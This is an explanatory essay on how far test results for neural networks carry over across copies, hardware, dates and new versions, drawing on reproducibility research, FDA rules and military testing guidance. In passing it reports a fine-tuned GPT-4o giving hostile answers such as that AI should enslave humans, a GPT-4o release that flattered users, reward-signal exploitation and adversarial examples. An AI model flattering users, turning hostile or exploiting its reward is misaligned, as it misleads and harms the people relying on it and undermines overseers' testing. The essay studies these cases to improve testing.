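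Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the timing of work on the GPU, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. Yuan and colleagues compared different set-ups but did not check whether repeated runs of the same batch gave different results, so their measurements don't settle the disagreement.

Batch-invariant code gives identical results on one type of hardware, but another type may still round differently. Higher precision makes differences rarer on all the hardware Yuan and colleagues tried, but it doesn't rule them out, and it roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs about a third less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

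Some answers are more likely than others to change when the same input is run again. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights, each on a single GPU, and batched every test question with one to 15 unrelated questions. They compared the probabilities the models gave to each token, not the finished texts. In all four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

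A model that is nearly certain of every token will therefore usually give the same output each time. Short answers are more likely to be reproduced exactly than long ones because they contain fewer tokens on which the model is uncertain. Fu and colleagues suggest that testers might estimate the risk of variation from a single run by counting the tokens with middling probabilities, which would take much less computation than asking the same question 1,000 times.

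### When the service is at fault

Rounding causes differences between copies that all work properly, but faults in the systems around a network can do much more damage without changing its weights. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. In a postmortem, Anthropic blamed three separate faults in its infrastructure.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. Karvonen and colleagues mention Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and a bug that systematically prevented the model from choosing its most likely tokens.

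One of the faults, a routing error, affected a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the error affected 16 per cent of that model's requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Heavy demand did not cause this, so it was a different problem from the batch effect.

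A test on a working installation could have measured the network accurately and still failed to show what these customers received. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, and each needs its own programs to carry out the arithmetic. Moving a frozen network to another server or platform preserves its weights but may change its outputs, so testers have to check them again.

Variation can also hide such faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance. If a service always gave the same answer to the same request, one changed answer would suggest a fault, but when answers normally vary, engineers need statistics to tell a fault from noise.

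Karvonen and colleagues devised a check for this situation. An inspector runs the service's text through a trusted copy of the model, using the same seed, and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same token at each step. Over 98 per cent of tokens match when both copies work properly. The inspector has to compare individual tokens because whole answers would seldom match. If each token had an independent 98 per cent chance of matching, only about 13 per cent of 100-token answers would match in full. A service with the wrong settings produces more mismatches, or larger ones. An inspector using this method could tell from 300 tokens, almost without error, whether a provider had compressed the weights to save memory.

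### Agents with tools and memory

An agent's behaviour depends on more than the user's request. Hydari and Iqbal list five parts of its state: the user's goal, the conversation so far, the agent's memory and retrieved documents, the tools available, and the environment, which includes files, databases and the clock.

Their example is an agent that handles requests for refunds. Given the same message from a customer, it may ask a question in one run, check the account in another, and pass the case to a human in a third. The difference may have started with a single token. It may also have started somewhere that has nothing to do with the model:

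| Where two runs can part | Example | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of token | a different random draw | fix the seed, the model and the context |
| Model's arithmetic | a different batch size or chip | control the server (a seed won't help) |
| Text given to the model | a newly retrieved policy document | save the exact text and use it again |
| Software around the model | a timeout that triggers a second attempt | fix the software version and the timing |
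| Tools and environment | an order that has since shipped | use recorded results or a frozen copy of the data |

An agent would do the same thing again if every item in its state were the same, down to the random numbers and the order of addition. In that narrow sense, the same input still gives the same output. But in ordinary use the state never recurs exactly, if only because the time has changed, so the premise is of little use.

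Testers can recreate the state by recording what every tool returned and playing it back. This is a good way to find out why an agent failed, or whether a new version of the software still handles an old case. It works only as long as the agent follows the recorded path. If the agent sends the order database a query that it didn't send the first time, the recording contains no answer. A frozen copy of the database can answer new queries, but it can't show how the agent would handle an order that changes halfway through the conversation.

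### Repeatable, predictable and correct

Even if an output is repeatable, it can be hard to predict, and a repeatable, predictable output can still be wrong. Charles Ovink, the UN official who used "non-deterministic" to mean less predictable and more adaptable, also warned the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that a system may be used in a different environment from the one it was tested in, and that data or algorithms may change after deployment.

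Neither problem concerns determinism. A new environment brings new inputs, which would be just as much of a problem for a deterministic system, and a network whose algorithm changes is no longer frozen. An engineer who heard Ovink's word "non-deterministic" might fix the seed and install batch-invariant code, but that would solve neither problem.

A system has *technical* predictability if it performs in use as it did in tests, and *operational* predictability if the people using it can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. Determinism contributes to technical predictability, because an input that was tested will give the same output in use. It contributes much less to operational predictability. A drone's image classifier may give the same label to the same picture every time, but its operator doesn't know which pictures the camera will take.

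*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises a finding by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that the predictability of autonomous weapons is neither static nor universally measurable. How well operators can anticipate a system depends partly on how well they understand it and partly on the environment. The same weapon, with its software unchanged, could be fairly predictable to a trained crew on a test range and quite unpredictable to a new crew in a city.

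Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. Their definition covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones, so a camera system that fails every night is highly predictable, and its owner can plan around the failure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. On this view, they should be able to anticipate how well and how safely a system will work, without needing to know its exact output.

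By that standard, a system that varies can be more predictable than one that doesn't. Anyone who had seen a few of the Feynman answers could have predicted the date of birth in all the others, even though the texts later diverged into 80 versions.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it had learned the wrong date of birth, batch-invariant code would have produced that date 1,000 times.

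### The case against a single repeatable answer

In January 2026, Joshi and colleagues argued that making language models deterministic is harmful. A language model represents many possible continuations with different probabilities, they say, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. They report that tests using one deterministic answer per question underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail. This matters most for safety, because a dangerous reply that a model rarely gives may never appear in such a test.

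Testing a chatbot at temperature 0 can miss rare replies. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 when it samples its answers. At temperature 0 it will almost certainly refuse every time, and a tester may conclude that it always refuses. If the tester draws 1,000 independent samples instead, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A product that samples its answers should therefore be tested with sampling, the setting its customers use.

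The objection is weaker as a case against determinism itself, because a deterministic system can still sample. SGLang's deterministic mode allows sampling with a seed for each request, although Joshi and colleagues treat a deterministic system as one that gives a single standard answer to each prompt, and their strictest form of repeatability forbids sampling. With seeds, a tester can run a prompt 1,000 times, see how the answers vary, and then exactly reproduce any of them, such as a dangerous reply that the developers want to study.

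Changes to the prompt also cause some of the failures they describe. They found that models that seem reliable on standard prompts often fail when somebody rewords or reorders the prompt. A reworded prompt is a different input, so testers should try many wordings whether or not the system is deterministic.

Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging, for checking new versions against old ones, and for some audits. For ordinary use they prefer two looser standards. The frequencies of different answers should stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches, and the meaning should stay the same even if the wording changes, as it did when the Feynman answers first divided between "Queens, New York" and "New York City".

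These standards suit a chatbot better than identical wording does, but they take more work to test. A tester can check that an answer is identical by running the model once more and using a program to compare the two strings. Checking that a dangerous reply still occurs about once in 1,000 times takes many thousands of runs, and a person or a program has to judge what each reply means.

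## How far a test result carries over to other copies, later dates and new versions

A test result matters to users only if it applies to the copy they have, on the day they use it. The argument for thorough testing assumes that a result from one copy of a frozen network holds for every copy and never expires. Equipment gives no such assurance, and engineers have developed a range of methods to make up for that. In brief, the two compare as follows:

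| Does a test result still hold… | Physical equipment | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| for another unit? | roughly, because units vary | exactly, if the arithmetic is the same |
| at a later date? | for a limited time, because parts wear | exactly, although the inputs may change |
| after a change? | often, for parts the change doesn't affect | not until somebody tests again |

### How engineers test things that vary and wear out

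Bolts from the same production line differ slightly because the steel varies and the cutting tools get blunt. Measuring a bolt's breaking strength destroys it, so manufacturers break a sample and sell the rest. If 5 per cent of a large batch are too weak, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no weak bolt is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. So if all 60 are strong enough, the manufacturer can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the batch are weak. But any untested bolt may still be weak, and next month's batch needs a new sample.

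Age adds a second difficulty. Many kinds of equipment fail often when new, rarely for some years after that, and often again when old, so a graph of the failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub seen from the side. Manufacturing flaws, such as bad soldering, cause most of the early failures. Chance events, such as voltage surges, cause many of the failures in the middle years, and wear causes the rise at the end.

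To deal with the early failures, manufacturers run new units for hours or days before shipping them, often at high temperature, so that the flawed ones fail in the factory. They call this *burn-in*. To learn about old age without waiting for it, they speed up ageing. Heat accelerates many of the chemical reactions that degrade electronics, and engineers use the Arrhenius equation to estimate by how much:

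acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the energy barrier of the reaction, k is a physical constant (0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose the barrier is 0.7 electronvolts, and engineers test a chip at 125 °C that will run at 55 °C in use. The acceleration is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven, or six weeks, represent nearly nine years of use. The estimate is valid only if this reaction is what eventually makes the chip fail, so it doesn't cover failures caused by vibration, for example.

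Safety margins cover much of the remaining uncertainty. US rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154 per cent of that load. The margin allows for a wing slightly weaker than the one Boeing tested and for a storm slightly worse than engineers expected.

A margin is useful because a wing that holds at 150 per cent of the load will also hold at 100 per cent. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the behaviour of physical systems mostly changes smoothly inside their limits, and engineers understand the exceptions, such as an aircraft close to the speed of sound. For most learned systems, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. A network needs no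 margin for wear or variation between copies, but engineers also can't use one to cover conditions they haven't tested.

### Exact copies and exact replay

A developer can check that two copies of a network are identical, which nobody can do for two bolts. A standard program turns the file of weights into a *hash*, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if even one digit of the file does. If a customer computes the same hash as the developer, the customer has the weights that the developer tested.

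Once testers have run an input through one copy of a network, running it through another reveals nothing new about the network, provided that both machines do the arithmetic in the same way. Repeating the test later makes no difference either. As the Department of Defense notes, software does not wear out, and the average time between failures, a common measure for equipment, is too simple for software. Sampling, burn-in and accelerated ageing are therefore not useful for testing the weights themselves. The chip still ages, and a memory error can corrupt the weights, but engineers can detect damage to the stored file by computing its hash again.

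Testers who have saved everything that affected a network's output can repeat the run exactly and reproduce a failure as often as they like. This is seldom possible with a physical machine. After a car crash, for example, investigators can only crash a similar car in a similar way.

Testers can then change one thing at a time and keep everything else the same, so each rerun is a controlled experiment. For the customer who needs an output of 1 everywhere from 0 to 2, the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) is right at 0.5 and wrong at 1.5. A tester can try the midpoint, 1.0, which is right, then 1.25 and 1.125, which are both wrong, halving the interval each time. Ten runs locate the point where the outputs go wrong to within a thousandth. With a photograph, a tester might restore the brightness, remove a shadow or cover a road sign, and see which change corrects the label.

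The internal values help with the diagnosis. At 1.5 the toy network's first hidden neuron gives 1.5 and the second gives 0, so the tester can see that the second neuron no longer offsets the first one's rise. US rules require the flight recorders of modern airliners to store at least 88 kinds of measurement, which cover a tiny part of what happens in an aircraft, whereas a network's testers can have every number. In a language model with 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 numbers for every token, the layers' outputs alone come to about 655,000 numbers per token. Testers needn't store them, because they can run the saved input again and read off whichever values they want, though they won't necessarily understand what those values mean.

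All this applies to the network, but less of it holds once the test includes sensors. The Department of Defense warns of "practical irreproducibility" in testing, because a tiny change in the input can alter the output sharply and a test team may be unable to recreate the original conditions closely enough to produce the same input. If a drone records the numbers that enter its network, however, the team can run exactly the same numbers through the network again. Its guidebook advises testers to specify their recording needs early in development, because the instruments will probably have to be built into the system.

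A test result for a frozen network holds for every copy and at any later date, so it carries over better than a test result for equipment.

### Do AI systems keep learning in use?

Developers usually ship frozen networks, which do not learn during operation, so last year's test result is not out of date merely because the network has been in use. Some other systems do keep learning, and an old result may no longer apply to them. The Department of Defense's statement that systems with machine learning "can continue to learn and change during operation" is true only of this second group.

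Medicine provides good evidence because manufacturers need permission to sell their devices. In its 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA placed medical algorithms on a spectrum from "locked" to continuously learning, and noted that those it had authorised were typically locked. After the FDA issued new guidance in December 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that devices on the market were still locked. Palantir had told the House of Lords committee that locked models were standard practice in machine learning generally.

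People may mistake a frozen network for one that is still learning because its behaviour seems to change. Often the supplier has replaced it with a new version under the same name. An agent may also have saved notes about a user and read them back later as part of its input. Sometimes the world has changed, so the network receives inputs unlike those in the tests.

The Department of Defense groups several such causes under *performance drift*, the gap that can develop between a system's performance in tests and in the field. They include changes in the environment, training data that differs from real conditions, learning that exploits the system's reward signal, and frequent software updates. Of these, only the learning requires weights that change during use.

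Suppose a classifier passed its tests on pictures taken in summer and starts making mistakes when it snows. It would have made the same mistakes on the same snowy pictures in July, so repeating the summer tests would only reproduce the summer results. The testers need snowy pictures, and someone has to monitor the system in use to notice that winter has changed its inputs. The old results are still true, but they now cover a smaller share of the inputs the system receives.

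### One fault in every copy

Identical copies also share their faults. Engineers often protect a machine by fitting a spare. If two pumps each fail on one flight in 1,000, independently of each other, both fail together on about one flight in a million. Now suppose that on one flight in 1,000 a network receives an input that triggers a fault. A spare copy that receives the same input fails too, so the chance of losing both is still one in 1,000.

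A software fault shared by two identical units destroyed Europe's Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in June 1996. The units measured the rocket's motion, with one active and one in reserve. A number grew too large for the space the software gave it, and the reserve unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason within a tenth of a second, and the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Neither unit had worn out or had a manufacturing flaw. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where the number had always stayed small enough.

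If the two copies have separate sensors, their inputs differ slightly, so the spare may avoid a fault that affects only a few exact pictures, but both copies will share a weakness that covers a whole class of pictures, such as cyclists at dusk. Copies across a fleet share such weaknesses too. A network that misreads a new road sign will misread it in every car that passes one, from the first day, whereas a bad batch of brake discs affects only the cars that got them, and the discs fail at different times. But one investigation can explain all the network's failures, and one update may correct them.

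Engineers can reduce the risk by making the spare different. The benefit is limited, because people who build separate systems tend to find the same things difficult. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers or small teams write a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Networks have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

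The Department of Defense describes a safer arrangement called *runtime assurance*, in which the network's spare is a simpler system that performs worse on average but is more dependable. A separate monitor chooses between the two from moment to moment. It may check whether the current input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a very small change to the input would alter the network's output. This arrangement requires more testing. Testers have to show that the monitor detects problems in time, that switching between the systems is quick and reliable, and that the spare can do the job when it takes over. They also have to look for new failures caused by interactions between the parts.

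### The Pentium division fault

Hardware, like software, can have design faults, so not all of its failures are random. Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 used a built-in table of 1,066 entries to do division. Every chip of that design had the same fault, because five of the entries were missing and the chip treated them as zero.

Most divisions never used the missing entries. The best-known division that did was 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The right answer begins 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Multiplying that faulty answer by 3,145,727 gave a result 256 lower than 4,195,835.

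Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, ran into the fault in June 1994 while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers. He spent months ruling out other causes and wrote to colleagues about it at the end of October. Other owners could confirm it in a minute by typing a division into a spreadsheet. A failure found on one machine was evidence about millions of others, just as a failure found in one copy of a network is evidence about its identical copies.

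Intel calculated that the fault would affect one in nine billion divisions of random numbers, so a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, estimated once every 24 days because it assumed that users did far more divisions, on numbers more likely to trigger the fault. Nearly all the difference came from the companies' assumptions about users. In December Intel offered to replace any affected chip and set aside 475 million dollars for the costs.

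Burn-in could not have revealed the fault, because heat has no effect on a missing table entry. Testing more units would not have helped either, since a thousand Pentiums would all have given 1.33374. Only a division that used the missing entry, or an inspection of the table, could reveal it. The methods that equipment makers use against random failures don't help with systematic faults, in a chip or in a network.

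### New weights make a new function

The advantages of copying and replay last as long as the weights stay the same. A network's weights define its function, so changing them nearly always changes the function. Developers change the weights when they *retrain* the network from the beginning with more examples, *fine-tune* it (train the finished network a little further on a smaller set of examples), or compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory and time.

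Compression looks the most harmless, since nobody is trying to teach the network anything. Suppose that training had produced this version of the toy network:

f(x) = max(0, 0.4x) + max(0, 1 − 0.4x)

The original network returns 1 for every input from 0 to 2.5, so it satisfies the customer who needs 1 from 0 to 2. To save memory, the developer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25, which changes 0.4 to 0.5. The compressed network returns 1 only from 0 to 2, which still meets the customer's requirement, so both versions pass every test in that range. At an input of 3, the original returns 1.2 and the compressed version returns 1.5. A tester who checked only the required range would correctly report that compression changed nothing there, but might wrongly assume the same for other inputs.

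Developers of large networks commonly reduce each weight from 16 bits to eight or four, and four bits can represent only 16 values. This reduction quickly changes the network's output, which is why the inspection method of Karvonen and colleagues can detect it.

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on the same questions. A developer would have missed this change by testing the new version only on programming or by relying on the original model's results.

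Equipment changes too, but engineers can often show that a modification leaves most of a machine unchanged. New seats don't affect an aircraft's engines, so the engine tests remain valid. When a network gets new weights, nobody can tell just by looking at them which outputs will stay the same, as the attempts to repair the toy network showed.

### The same score with different answers

A developer who replaces a network usually compares the average scores of the two versions. This comparison can hide a lot. Suppose that each version labels 900 out of 1,000 photographs correctly:

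| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 60 |

The old and new versions of a network can both score 90 per cent even though the new one fails on 40 photographs that the old one handled correctly. If those are the 40 that show children near a road, the update has made the product more dangerous.

*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves. Even when a model and its compressed version had close scores, some answers had changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right.

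OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company later said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the version beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery.

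Developers can catch much of this with *regression testing*, which means repeating old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken. Retesting is easier for a network than for a car, which partly offsets the network's disadvantages. Repeating a crash-test programme destroys a fleet of cars, whereas a computer can rerun a million saved inputs overnight and list every answer that has changed, as long as the developer compares the answers one by one rather than comparing two averages.

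Rerunning old inputs is less useful for finding a network's worst behaviour. The Department of Defense recommends looking for this with searches in which each test's result determines the next input, much as an attacker would. Such a search is tailored to the weaknesses of one network. If a new version handles all the inputs that defeated the old one, the developers have made progress, but the new version may have other weak points. They therefore have to start the search again, which takes much more work than a rerun.

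### How the FDA handles new versions

US rules on medical devices largely treat a retrained network as something new. A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA expected this requirement to cover many cases of retraining on new data. Its examples were making a program better at finding suspicious lesions in mammograms, extending one to scanners from other manufacturers, and approving one for children after testing it on adults.

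The rule is sound, but a manufacturer that wants to retrain every few months would have to apply each time, and so might leave a known weakness in place. Congress therefore allowed an alternative in December 2022, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again.

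The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan list the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The description of the tests must include pass marks fixed in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three elements.

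A company that sells a program for reading mammograms might plan to retrain it every year. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a collection of images from hospitals that supplied no training data. A version that meets this threshold can go on sale at once, but the plan doesn't cover one that falls short.

The FDA authorises a version of the network that does not yet exist. It can't assume that the old version's test results will hold for the new one, so it relies on the new version being put through the same test procedure. How much protection this gives depends on the pass marks. A plan with a single overall pass mark would let through a new version that misses 40 tumours the old one found, as long as it finds 40 others that the old one missed. The FDA asks manufacturers to show that a modified device remains safe and effective across all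 the groups of patients it is meant for, which should reveal a loss concentrated in one group. A requirement to examine every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong would be stricter.

Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under that plan, so a series of small updates can't shift the standard that competitors have to meet.

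A plan may cover both manual and automatic updates. In automatic updates, the software retrains itself and installs the result, so the network is no longer frozen and a test result holds only until the next update. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, such as language models, and asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

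### New versions of military systems

The Department of Defense states in its guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Most of its reasons concern the network itself: outputs that are hard to predict, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and a huge number of weights that nobody can readily interpret. It also cites how quickly developers change the systems, which makes it harder to generalise from any one test. Freezing the weights for longer would ease only the last of these problems.

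With most conventional systems, the armed services can reduce or disband the test team once the equipment is in the field. The guidebook advises against this for AI. When developers change a network on purpose, they may have to update the test data, recheck the new model and its data, and renew the certification that it complies with the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The services therefore have to keep paying for testers, tools and test sites. The department also recommends introducing a system in phases and setting performance thresholds in advance, so that users know when to intervene.

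The directive also requires developers to show, before an autonomous weapon enters service, that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement can conflict with the need to retest. A quick correction to the conventional code around a network may be small and easy to check, but retraining the network to correct a fault yields a new function, which takes time to retest. A commander who has to choose between a known fault and an untested correction may be safer withdrawing the weapon until the tests are complete.

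Lawyers who review weapons face a similar question about modified versions. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in its 2006 guidance that the Article 36 duty also covers an existing weapon that a state modifies in a way that alters its function.

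For a gun or a missile, it is usually clear whether a modification alters the function. Retraining a weapon's target classifier leaves its purpose and casing unchanged, and perhaps its average score, but the classifier may now treat some civilian vehicles as military ones. A lawyer who relied on the old test results to conclude that the weapon could distinguish the two would need new results. Reviewing every small update from the beginning would be slow, so a state could borrow the FDA's approach and agree in advance which tests a new version must pass and which changes require a full review. The pass marks would need to cover the mistakes that matter in law, such as attacks on civilians, because an average over all targets could hide them.

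The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's use of AI, on 14 October 2026. The report bears on testing only indirectly, because it deals mainly with who is responsible for the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, and its recommendations concern roles, meetings and staff. It describes a Responsible AI Division whose tasks include building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the division had filled three of its ten posts by February.

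In an earlier report, from December 2025, that deals more directly with weapons testing, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the military services revise their policies to require testing in repeated rounds, with testers involved from the planning stage. Repeated rounds suit neural networks because each new version needs its own test results.

For its October report, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes reports that seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know whether there would be any. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February. Without monitoring, users of a frozen network may not notice when its inputs no longer resemble the test inputs, or when a new version fails on cases the old one handled correctly.

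## How many inputs there are, and what one test says about the others

A test result covers only the input tested, even if it holds for every copy of the network. If the *input space*, the set of all inputs a system could receive, is small enough, testers can try every input and don't have to guess about any.

### Counting the inputs

Computers often store a number in 32 bits, each 0 or 1, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values. At a billion tests a second, a computer could run the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) on all of them in a little over four seconds. About 1.07 billion of those values lie from 0 to 1, so a tester could confirm in about a second that the network returns 1 for each of them.

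A second input number makes this impossible in practice, because each value of one number can occur with each value of the other:

| Input | Possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Two 12-bit sensor readings | 16.8 million | 0.02 seconds |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 20 tokens of text | about 10⁹⁴ | 3 × 10⁷⁷ years |
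| A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels | more than 10^362,000 | more than 10^362,000 years |

The figure for text comes from Hydari and Iqbal, who assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The image has 150,528 colour values, three for each pixel, and each value has 256 possible levels. Most of the possible images are random speckle that no camera would produce, but nobody knows how to list the realistic ones.

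A billion times as much computing power would reduce the 585 years to 18 seconds. It would make no noticeable difference for the image, because it would lower an exponent of more than 362,000 by only nine.

Complete testing is therefore realistic for little besides some small controllers. A controller that reads two 12-bit sensors has only 16.8 million possible inputs. If its network also uses the previous three readings from each sensor, it takes eight numbers as input, and complete testing would take about 2.5 trillion years.

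A tester who only runs a model and reads its answers can't avoid trying every input by choosing tests cleverly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that to guarantee a property of a language model for all texts up to a given length, such a tester must in the worst case try every one. If one text remains untried, a model could give the same answers on all the others and still fail on that one. To conclude anything about untried inputs, the tester has to know something more about the system.

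### Why engineers trust products they have only partly tested

Engineers rely on partly tested products all the time, so they must have this extra knowledge. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains where they get it. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, had just resigned from a panel on computing for the American missile-defence programme. He wanted to explain why nobody could trust the software the programme would need.

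Some products have so few states that people can test them all. A traffic light with three lamps, for example, has only eight combinations of on and off.

Other products behave continuously. A bridge within its normal range sags slightly more when it carries slightly more weight. Parnas wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in the input always cause correspondingly small changes in the output. Engineers test some points, check that every part stays within its range, and use mathematics for the points in between.

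Computer chips have too many states to test and don't behave continuously, but manufacturers build them from many copies of a few small circuits. They can test each small circuit completely and rely on the regular pattern for the rest. Parnas noted that the design errors people find usually occur in the parts that don't repeat.

Parnas argued that ordinary software lacks these advantages. It has a vast number of states and little repetition, and a tiny change in the input can make it execute different code. In 1985 he thought that building programs from small, well-organised parts and reasoning about them with mathematical logic were both worthwhile remedies, but far from sufficient.

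### Why continuous, repetitive networks still surprise people

A neural network seems to have two advantages that ordinary software lacks. Most common networks are continuous, because they multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero, and none of these operations makes the output jump. They are also highly repetitive, with huge numbers of neurons that all do the same kind of arithmetic.

Neurons share their arithmetic but have different weights, so testing one doesn't show whether the others have learned the right thing. Repetition is more useful in a chip, where identical circuits do identical jobs and engineers can test one to learn about the others.

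Continuity is a weaker property than the one Parnas relied on. A continuous function can still be so steep that a tiny change in the input changes the output a lot. To learn about nearby inputs from a test, people need a limit on the steepness, called a *Lipschitz bound*. If the bound is L, the output can change by at most L times the change in the input.

The toy network's output never changes faster than its input, so L is 1. Suppose a tester tries the 11 inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and gets an output of 1 each time. Every other input from 0 to 1 is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its output must lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

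This method fails for images, partly because they have so many values. Testing every combination of ten points for each of 150,528 values would require 10^150,528 tests.

The slope is often steep, too. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to an image could alter the label a network gave it. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) say that the problem remains unresolved and give the example of a car's vision system failing to recognise pedestrians.

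Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a network scores "cat" 3 points above "dog" for a certain photograph. Near this photograph, the gap changes linearly with each of the 150,528 colour values, with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. The colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so changing one value by one step moves the gap by about 0.00004. But if every value changes by one step in the direction that narrows the gap, the gap moves by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9 points. "Dog" then leads by about 2.9 points, although the picture looks the same.

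Random tests would almost certainly miss this. If every value moved one step in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel and the gap would typically change by about 0.015. A tester could try a million random variations of the photograph without changing the label, but an attacker who knows the weights can calculate the harmful directions at once.

The label itself isn't continuous. The scores move smoothly, but the label switches from "cat" to "dog" the moment one score overtakes the other.

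A small Lipschitz bound would rule out such surprises, but the bounds that are easy to calculate are usually large. A simple method is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a difference. If each of ten layers can triple it, the bound is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Under that bound, a change of one colour step could move the output by as much as 232. The true limit may be far lower, because the layers need not all enlarge the same difference by their maximum, but this method doesn't account for that.

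Developers can also train a network to keep the bound low everywhere. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* reports that this lowers accuracy and guarantees the output only for very small input changes, because it also restrains the parts of a language model that must react strongly to particular words.

### Text has no tiny changes

A pixel can be made slightly darker, but the smallest possible change to a text is to add, remove or replace a whole token, which may reverse the meaning. "Do not give the patient aspirin" and "Do give the patient aspirin" differ by one word, and a good model should respond to them differently. A guarantee that small changes never matter would therefore be a fault in a model that reads text, though it would be welcome for photographs.

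Testers can count the variants of a short text that differ from it by one or two tokens, and sometimes try them all. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a text of 20 tokens has about a million variants with one token replaced. Trying them all takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 variants a second. With two tokens replaced, there are about 475 billion variants, which would take 15 years. Most of these variants are nonsense, and they often don't include natural rewordings, which can change half the tokens.

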